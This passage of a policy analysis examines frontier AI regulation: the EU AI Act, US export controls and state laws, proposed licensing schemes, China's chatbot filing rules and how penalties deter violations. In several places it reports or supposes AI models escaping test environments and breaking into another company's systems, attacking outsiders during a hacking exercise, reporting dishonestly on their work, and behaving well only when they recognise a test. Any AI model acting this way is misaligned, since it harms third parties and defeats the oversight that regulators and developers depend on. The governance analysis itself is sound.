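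Part of the difficulty is a shortage of staff. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on AI safety across the whole office. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that resources did not match the task, and Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that critics still objected in October to the pace and resources of enforcement.

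The AI Office gets outside help from a scientific panel of sixty independent experts, which held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control and whether people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. That channel may help a small office more than another dozen inspectors would, because the people most likely to know that a model misbehaved, or that a manager ignored a warning, work at the developer.

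Before August, lack of access to models limited the AI Office more than lack of staff. The office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now punish companies that refuse access, but it still needs people who know how to evaluate a model once they have its weights.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

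Both cases concern what models did during tests inside a company, and the AI Act exempts research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) explains that Recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, also excludes models used for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Once such a model goes on the market, its provider has to comply. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission has a case point out that the break-ins happened during testing.

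The exemption makes sense for most research. A university that builds a small experimental model should not have to write a risk report for EU regulators before it can test its idea. But legislators wrote the exemption mainly with products in mind, and products can't hurt the public until somebody sells them. An AI agent in a laboratory can reach the public through a faulty network setting, even if it isn't for sale.

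There are several ways around the objection. Sol was already public, and outside developers were ranking it against its competitors that same month, so it is hard to describe as a prototype awaiting release. The Commission could also argue that the violation lay in the company's risk assessment rather than in the test. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company that sells a model has to consider what the model might do if it gets out of control, and it would be hard to justify leaving out the company's own test environment.

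The law is less certain for the other OpenAI model, which had not been released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume the Act doesn't apply to a model just because they haven't released it. Recital 97 gives this argument some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might not qualify for this exclusion if it uses an unreleased model to write code for its public products, or if the model breaks into another company's customer records. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and no court has decided how much weight this one carries.

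Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents. If so, whether the authorities hear about a model's escape could depend on whether it was on sale. A developer would then have the least duty to report on its newest and least understood models. The Commission may therefore gain more from a court ruling on this point than from any fine.

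### The American letter

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly said that it did not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system resulted in practice.

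On June 12, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it would need an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company shut down both models worldwide, including for Americans.

The wording of the requirement helps explain why. In American export law, the term "foreign person" includes people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, apart from refugees and others with protected status. A company that sells subscriptions online usually knows a customer's email address and payment details, but not the customer's nationality. If a business buys access for 5,000 employees, the developer may not even know their names. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let in a German engineer in Texas, and it would have locked out an American on holiday in Rome. The quickest way to be sure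 of complying was to cut off every customer.

The order led to a lawsuit. Access to the models returned on July 1, less than three weeks after the letter. OpenAI had also initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order.

The testing framework still isn't public, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose details. It makes sense to keep the exact tests secret, but the administration could still publish what they cover and the standard for passing. Without that information, a new developer can't know what officials expect of its model, and the public can't tell whether the tests cover alignment at all or only what malicious users could do with a model.

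### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department may not have had the legal power to send the letter. American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to make or use a controlled item. An export occurs when any of these leaves the country. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to a laboratory in Paris, that would clearly be an export, but the need for a licence would depend on the rules for that item.

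But when a researcher in Paris types a question into Claude, the weights stay where they are and only the answer is sent to Paris. That answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained the design of a restricted missile part, but not if it were a translated menu. A licence requirement for all use by foreign persons covers both, so it makes sense only if using the model is itself an export.

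The department's earlier guidance makes it hard to argue that existing export controls cover remote access. In 2009 the department advised that letting customers use computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export, though sending them controlled software would be. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that not everyone agreed the existing law covered it. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

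The best argument on the government's side is that controlling only copies of the weights would defeat the law's purpose, because someone who can give unlimited orders to a hacking agent through a website has most of what a copy would provide. A foreign intelligence service could avoid the law by buying a subscription. The regulations also let the department tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence for exports that other companies may make freely. Separate provisions cover services that Americans provide to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies. But none of these provisions defines serving an ordinary foreign customer as an export, and the department can't use a letter to give itself a power that Congress did not grant.

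A company that wants to test this in court starts at a disadvantage, because Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets judges strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The company has to show something more serious, such as that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. That takes time, and few companies can wait for a ruling while their main product is switched off. An order based on a doubtful legal theory can therefore still achieve its aim if the company has to obey it for long enough.

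There is a serious case for giving a government this kind of power, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software might do great damage while officials are still collecting documents. The government can reverse a mistaken shutdown a few weeks later, but it can't reverse a successful attack on a hospital network. Requiring officials to prove a violation before they act works much better for missing records than for a model that may be dangerous today.

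The objections are just as practical. A developer that can lose its product overnight, without having failed a published test, doesn't know what it should do differently. Customers that rely on the model, which may include hospitals, lose it too. Foreign buyers who learn that officials can turn off an American model without notice have a reason to choose one from another country, and that model may have weaker safeguards. Some of these objections would be much weaker if the government had to give its reasons, act under a clear statute and defend the order before a judge within days.

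Even a lawful order of this kind would be poorly suited to enforcing alignment. Restricting foreign users can reduce misuse by foreigners, but a model that oversteps its limits is just as likely to do so when the user is American.

### California and New York

State laws require much less than the AI Act, but they have existed long enough to show what disclosure can do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of computation, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using models internally, which gives California some information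 about models before release.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

| Law | Enforceable from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
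| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A million-dollar fine is small for a company with the $500 million in revenue that brings it under SB 53's main duties, and trivial for OpenAI. The law relies more on embarrassment and on holding companies to their promises.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify on that ground, because nobody was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The exception for evaluations protects developers who test for deception, which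 they should do, but it leaves room for argument about whether it covers an agent that escapes from a test intended to measure something else.

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned alignment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" risk for hacking. The group said that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can sue under the act, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

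The allegation was possible only because SB 53 makes a company's plan binding. Before that, a developer could depart from its safety policy without breaking the law. The disagreement also gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans. A developer that promises a particular safeguard at a particular level of capability can be sued for leaving it out, whereas one that promises "appropriate measures" can nearly always say it took them.

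### What officials have had to decide

None of these authorities has had to determine whether a model is aligned. The Commerce Department's requirement depended on who was using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AI Office is asking whether two companies understood their risks and secured their test environments. If California took up the complaint against OpenAI, the state's lawyers would have to interpret the company's framework. Officials can settle these questions with documents, witnesses and ordinary technical checks.

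The June shutdown worked quickly for the same reason. The department did not have to prove anything about how the models behaved, and one American company could stop serving both models. The department could not have done the same to a model that thousands of strangers had already downloaded. The speed shows how much control a government has over a developer within its reach, but it shows little about whether the government would use that control on the right model.

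Mythos 5 itself is a reason for doubt. In July, the same month that access returned, the model attacked outsiders during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute was not testing the version on sale, but the exercise produced the clearest public evidence of the model's misalignment. The institute had no power to order a recall, and the department that could stop the model had let it return a few weeks earlier.

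Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to giving one body the power both to test models and to act on the results. Under Article 92, the Commission could obtain the weights of a model such as Sol, run tests that OpenAI never sees, and use the results to justify a withdrawal under Article 93. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, it has so far only asked questions. If it goes further, a unit of a few dozen people will have to decide how much bad behaviour in a test justifies withdrawing a product used by millions, and then defend that threshold in court.

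## How would a licence to deploy AI work?

Under the AI Act, the Commission must justify taking a model off the European market, so a model stays on sale if the evidence about it is unclear. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot release a model until they have shown an official that it meets the standard. Unclear evidence therefore delays the release. No test can yet prove that a frontier model is aligned, so much of the evidence will be unclear, and legislators have to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

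### From application to suspension

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme for the United States, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a model above a set size would tell the regulator and then apply for permission to train it. The application would describe the model, its training data and the timetable, and show that safety measures and data centre security were in place.

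The developer would also have to forecast the model's scores on standard tests at several points during training. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the regulator could compare each forecast with the saved copy's actual score. A company that overestimates its model would pay for unnecessary precautions, and one that underestimates it would risk a halt in training.

A board of officials and independent experts would decide whether an AI project could move from one stage to the next. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the developer could offer it.

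The forecasts work better for capability than for alignment. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, but they have no comparable method for predicting whether it will stay within its authorisation. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing hard tasks but worse at reporting honestly what it had done. A developer could have accurately forecast the gain in capability without foreseeing the drop in honesty.

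Licence conditions are more promising, because an inspector can check many of them directly. A licence could specify the tools an agent may use, the actions that need a person's approval, and how long the company must keep its logs. It would also have to identify the version of the model it covers, because a developer can change an approved model by training it further or connecting it to new software, and nobody knows in advance which small changes will matter. One workable rule would require a fixed set of tests after every change to the weights, and a new licence application if the results changed by more than a set margin.

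After release, the company would report incidents and the regulator would keep testing the model. If the model no longer met the licence conditions, the regulator could suspend the licence, and the company would have to stop selling access while it contested the suspension. Because this is a strong power, a fair statute would also entitle the company to written reasons and a quick hearing.

### What should trigger the requirement?

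A licensing law must first specify who needs to apply. Most proposals base this on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Capability is closer to what the public cares about, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even deployed. A law could also require approval for certain uses, such as controlling a water pump or screening patients. That would cover a weak model in a dangerous job, but it would work poorly for general-purpose agents, whose users choose the job later.

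In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, suggested another yardstick. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) credits it to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

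(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose the model gave the two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and needs no exam questions, and a developer can track it throughout the early stage of training. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought it was easy to game and would probably push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. He published his company's figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate.

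These objections are strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the limit could use it to keep improving its model. Models also learn to earn rewards by shortcuts during reinforcement learning, so the limit could make alignment worse by pushing developers towards it. A developer can also game the limit by making a model spread its guesses more evenly, which raises its perplexity even if the word it ranks first never changes. An inspector with the weights could undo this, though perhaps not subtler tricks.

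Human ability is also an odd reference point for perplexity. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, although those models were far less useful than a competent office worker. Perplexity could still be one of several triggers, and a developer would have to apply for a licence as soon as its model reached any of them. A poor measure would then matter less, because a model that didn't reach one threshold could still reach another.

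### What a government could license

| Licence for | What the regulator examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Staff, security, safety record | A bad model from a careful company |
| The training run | Forecasts, safeguards, data centre | Behaviour that nobody forecast |
| Internal deployment | Early tests, permissions, monitoring | Problems that appear only with customers |
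| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | Harm done before release |
| The professional user | Qualifications, purpose, supervision | Faults in the model |

A licence for a developer resembles a banking licence. It identifies a responsible company and means the regulator doesn't have to re-examine the same security arrangements for every model. But revoking it could close the whole business, so officials would probably hesitate to do so over one bad release.

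Licensing the training run lets the state act before there is a model to steal or lose control of. Belfield suggests that a duty to notify the government could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually into the kind of pre-approval that regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. However, officials would be judging a plan, and a model can turn out badly even when the developer's plan looks sensible.

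Officials have the most evidence at release, including tests of the finished product, but a licence required only then would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in. Preventing one would mean requiring companies to get permission before they give a new model powerful tools or a possible route to the internet, even for an internal test.

Licensing users works best against misuse. A state could allow only security firms to use a capable hacking model, much as only some people may prescribe morphine. But a qualified user can't stop an agent from concealing its actions, unless the qualification covers how to supervise agents. For alignment, the most useful combination is therefore to license the developer, require it to get permission before deploying a model internally and again before releasing it, and hold it responsible for both.

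### How far the comparison with medicines goes

American drug approval grew out of a mass poisoning. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. At first the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials to test whether drugs worked.

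AI developers today have some of the freedom Massengill had, and the central idea of drug licensing applies well to AI. The company knows far more about its product than any customer does, and barring it from selling until it has shared convincing evidence gives it a reason to produce that evidence. There would be few applicants, so regulators could examine each one closely.

Drug law also offers a useful model for regulating internal testing, because it lets the state control experiments as well as sales. An American company must send the FDA its laboratory results and trial plan, then wait 30 days for objections, before it may give a new drug to its first human volunteer. The case for controlling experiments is in one respect stronger for AI, because Hugging Face, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part.

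Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because it is hard to define the product. A pill has a fixed composition and dose, and the FDA approves it for a named illness. The same AI model may be used as a tutor and as an unsupervised programmer, with different tools and instructions for each. Testing it as a tutor provides little evidence about how it will behave as a programmer.

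They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. An FDA reviewer may not know how often a drug damages the liver, but knows to check for liver damage. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with a new kind of agent, let alone how likely each failure is. Risks can also spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for the finished service, which makes it unclear who should apply for the licence.

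Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, and they expect regulators to learn from less demanding rules and from better tests. The FDA developed in roughly this way, but it learned partly from people's deaths, and a regulator of very capable AI might not get many chances to learn like that. Starting early would give officials the practice they need before the stakes rise, but waiting would reduce the risk of writing a badly chosen test into law, where it is difficult to remove.

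### The two kinds of mistake

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. The regulator's test catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 15% of the safe ones. On average, the regulator refuses 8 unsafe models and 13.5 safe ones, and approves 2 unsafe ones. About 2.5% of the 78.5 models it approves are unsafe, compared with 10% without the test, but nearly two thirds of the models it refuses are safe.

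Each of these figures depends on assumptions that a real regulator could not take for granted.

| Situation | Unsafe refused | Unsafe approved | Safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Only 1 model in 100 is unsafe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14.9 |
| Stricter pass mark: catches 95%, wrongly fails 40% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Half the unsafe models recognise the test and behave | 4 | 6 | 13.5 |
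| Every refused developer may resubmit the same model once | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2 |

If unsafe models are rare, about 19 in 20 refusals are mistakes, even though the test is as accurate as before. Developers would have some reason to complain, and politicians might conclude that the regulator was useless just as most companies had become careful.

The stricter pass mark blocks 1.5 more unsafe models but also 22.5 more safe ones, or 15 safe models for each additional unsafe one. It is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does more than 15 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That is probably true of an agent that might attack hospitals but not of one that sometimes misfiles invoices, so the pass mark should depend on what the model could do if it went wrong.

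Test recognition is more worrying because the regulator might misread the result. Refusals fall from 21.5 to 17.5, which looks like progress, while the number of unsafe models on the market triples. If the second result doesn't depend on the first, resubmission lets most of the wrongly refused safe models through, but it also gives every refused unsafe model another chance to pass. A regulator could avoid this by using new tests and requiring the developer to explain what it had changed.

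The regulator in the example would know which models it had refused or approved, but not which of those decisions were mistakes. To estimate its catch rate, it could secretly add some deliberately misaligned models to the queue, like the one in which Anthropic's researchers planted a hidden objective, and count how many its staff found. The estimate would be better than a guess, but probably too optimistic, since planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

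### China's licence for chatbots

China has had something close to a licence since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register, which in practice covers most chatbots. The company assesses its own service or hires an assessor, then sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose officials run their own tests. The official term is closer to "filing" than "licensing", but a company breaks the rules if it launches before its filing is accepted.

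In February 2024, a technical document called TC260-003 set numerical pass marks for these duties. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025 and kept the main ones.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
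| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

TC260-003 lists 31 risks, ranging from undermining the state to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information. An assessor can usually judge an answer by reading it. The limit on refusing legitimate questions is sensible, because without it a company could pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything. It plays the same role as the count of safe models refused in the example above.

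The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 500 by the following autumn. Apps that only connect to a registered model go through an easier local procedure. These numbers show that a state can get hundreds of companies to apply, test their products and wait for an answer while its own industry still grows quickly. They leave out how many services officials rejected and how many companies gave up.

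The system has gaps that matter for any country thinking of copying it. It covers services offered to the public in China and exempts research and internal use, so it would not cover an AI that escaped from a company's test environment. Companies also write much of the question bank. And because the test applies to the service, a company can pass by adding a separate filter that blocks bad answers, which is easier than making the model itself pass. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's chatbot saw it start answering politically sensitive questions and then delete the text. Anyone who downloads such a model's weights gets it without the filter.

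TC260-003 did mention alignment. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including that AI might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. But it set no test, sample size or pass mark for any of these risks. China could enforce rules about what a chatbot says because officials could write down which answers they wanted, but on deception it could only urge companies to pay attention.

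### What the American proposals could block

California came close to enacting a licensing law in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). States then turned to laws that require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus was emerging on this approach.

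Licensing returned to the policy debate in 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch after the June directive against Anthropic. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, treats as effectively a government approval. A group of senators wanted the rules to be public. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) argues that a rigorous and predictable review needs a statute, so that companies and their customers can understand it.

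Three comprehensive bills had been proposed by early December, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests or decides | What the government could block |
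|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test | Release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations test | Models found to be dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Dangerous releases, and growth in capability beyond set limits |
| Shutdown bill | Homeland Security decides | A model already in use, in certain emergencies |
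| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Risky training, and early use of a much stronger model to build the next |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing a model, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. Under the other two, a developer could release its model unless the government intervened, which leaves officials with more of the work when the evidence is unclear.

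The FRONTIER Act started as a bipartisan bill in July and now has only one lead sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan. It is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. However, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a strong emergency power in the July version, which let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Most alignment failures would not meet that test. For example, few officials would sign such a finding about an agent that lies about its work.

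Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. Government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so the bill could cover an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face case. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A developer would be liable for unintended actions that its model took against third parties. This comes close to a rule against misalignment, although a court would apply it only after the harm had occurred.

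Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, described the aim as bringing in "an outside set of eyes", according to Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill's main weakness is that, although emergency orders would be available almost at once, most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028.

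Representative Ted Lieu's shutdown bill is much narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it in July, shortly after the Hugging Face incident became public. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later backed a switch for models that "go rogue". Congress may find a shutdown power easier to pass because it needs no general standard of alignment. But the power helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI failed to do so in the Hugging Face incident.

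AI companies have made proposals too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Dario Amodei's plan, published the next month as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went much further. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wanted to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, though he opposes a general pause.

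The waiting period applies to a use that most licences ignore, which is helping to train the next model. A misaligned model that writes advertising copy does limited damage, but one that helps to train its successor could pass its faults on. Two or three months would give evaluators time to find some of these faults. They would be less likely to find a fault that the model hides whenever it recognises a test, unless they used the time to monitor the model doing real work.

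### Delay

An FDA review takes six to ten months, while OpenAI had planned to release a new model one month after GPT-6 Astra. If five developers each submitted a new model every two months, the regulator would receive 30 applications a year. It would have about five under review at any time if each review took 60 days, and 20 if each took eight months. In eight months, a developer would also have built four more models by the time the regulator approved the first.

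Critics of drug approval have long argued that delay leads to deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and blamed the law for most of the fall. Others replied that some of the missing drugs would have been worthless, and the law was partly meant to keep such drugs out. With AI, delay can also reduce safety. If Claude Opus 5.5 held back in the UK institute's simulations because it was better aligned than Mythos 5, a slow review of Opus 5.5 would have kept people using the less aligned model.

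Supporters have good answers to part of this objection. In *Certified Safe*, officials and the developer agree on the requirements and plan the experiments during training, so testing can begin as soon as the model is ready, although running the experiments and checking the results still takes time. A regulator could also give priority to a replacement that fixes a known fault. American companies already face delays from officials who have published no criteria. In June, lawmakers from both parties had to ask the Commerce Department what it expected before it would lift the controls on Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Companies could plan more easily for a fixed 60-day review. But the review would still delay deployment, and even 60 days could matter if a foreign rival faces no review.

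### Entrenched incumbents

A company that already has lawyers, evaluators and a secure data centre can more easily afford a licence. To use invented figures again, a $20 million application would add 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion project and 20% to that of a $100 million one. The large company may even welcome the expense if it keeps the small one out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

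The usual reply is to exempt small developers. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte praised the July FRONTIER Act for tying coverage to large investments in AI research, so that smaller companies could spend their time building. Belfield argues that anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for the paperwork, which would be a small fraction of the total cost.

This protects the start-up with 20 employees but not the company about to cross the threshold. That company is the most likely to challenge the leaders, and it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Duties that rise in steps, as in the FRONTIER Act, make the increase in cost less sudden. *Certified Safe* raises the possibility of subsidies for smaller applicants. A regulator could also publish its methods and run the tests itself at no charge, although it would need to keep the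 actual questions secret.

### Missing expertise

A licensing agency has to understand models that their own developers don't fully understand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, would need the staff and tools to keep up with every release before a testing requirement could be effective. An agency without those resources would have to either approve models it had barely examined or delay every release.

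One response is to use private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, argues in remarks published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition would probably attract talent faster than government salaries would. It could also lead developers to choose the verifier most likely to pass them, as banks once shopped around for favourable credit ratings. The July FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. Those reports may reveal the problem, but they won't prevent it.

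The institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent. Developers' fees could fund it. American drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992, and they don't choose their reviewers. If five AI developers each paid $40 million a year, and each specialist with equipment cost $500,000 a year, the testing agency could employ 400 specialists, about 11 times as many people as the EU's unit for the most advanced models had in August.

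Recruiting the specialists would be harder than paying them, since most of the best candidates work for, or hold shares in, the companies they would inspect. Even 400 good specialists could not test whether a model is aligned, because nobody yet knows how to measure alignment, which is why *Certified Safe* lists better evaluation techniques among its most urgent recommendations. They could, however, check that a developer had met the conditions of its licence, repeat the developer's experiments, and refuse a model that attacked strangers in a test. An agency that did those things reliably would be stricter than any current AI regulator.

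## Would inspections and penalties make developers comply?

A developer that ignores a condition of its licence usually gains something by it, such as an earlier launch. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh such gains against the punishment they expect. If breaking a rule earns a company g, and the regulator catches and fines violators with probability p, a fine of F deters the company when

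p × F > g.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a delay that the rules require. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the gain only if the chance of detection were above one in three. Inspections increase the expected fine by making detection more likely, and higher penalties also increase it.

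Becker pointed out that a government can double the fine, halve the chance of detection, and keep the expected penalty the same. Because the law caps the fine, a government can't rely on enormous fines and a few inspectors, though that would seem to be the cheapest policy, since inspectors cost money and fines bring it in. Under less generous assumptions, a one-in-three chance of detection isn't enough to make developers comply.

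| Assumption | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| The company pays the maximum fine at once | 33% |
| It pays two years later and could earn 10% a year on the money | 40% |
| The regulator also wrongly fines 10% of companies that comply | 43% |
| The fine is half the maximum | 67% |
| The fine is a third of the maximum | Even certain detection only cancels the gain |

Wrongful fines weaken the incentive to comply because a company that obeys the rules can still be fined. Fines give it a reason to comply only to the extent that cheating raises its risk of being fined.

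Fining a company also takes several steps. If regulators have an 80% chance of looking at the right records, a 60% chance of recognising the violation and a 70% chance of winning in court, the company pays in about 34% of cases. That is barely enough to deter violations, even with the maximum fine.

Becker's condition assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule. But a developer can release a model without knowing it is misaligned, and if a penalty applies only to known faults, the developer has a reason not to look for them. A legislature can avoid this by penalising skipped tests, deleted logs and late reports, which are also easier for an inspector to prove.

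### What inspectors can see

The chance of detection depends heavily on what inspectors may examine.

| Access to | What an inspector can learn |
|---|---|
| The product on sale | How the model behaves with its normal safeguards |
| Early versions, without filters and with their full written reasoning | What the model tends to do, and some of its reasons |
| Weights and training data | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and some hidden objectives |
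| Logs of the model's work inside the company | What it did outside tests, and whether monitors noticed |
| Staff, messages and internal reports | What the company knew, and when |

An inspector with access to the company's logs might discover in an afternoon that the developer in the example had skipped its delay, which using the product alone would never reveal.

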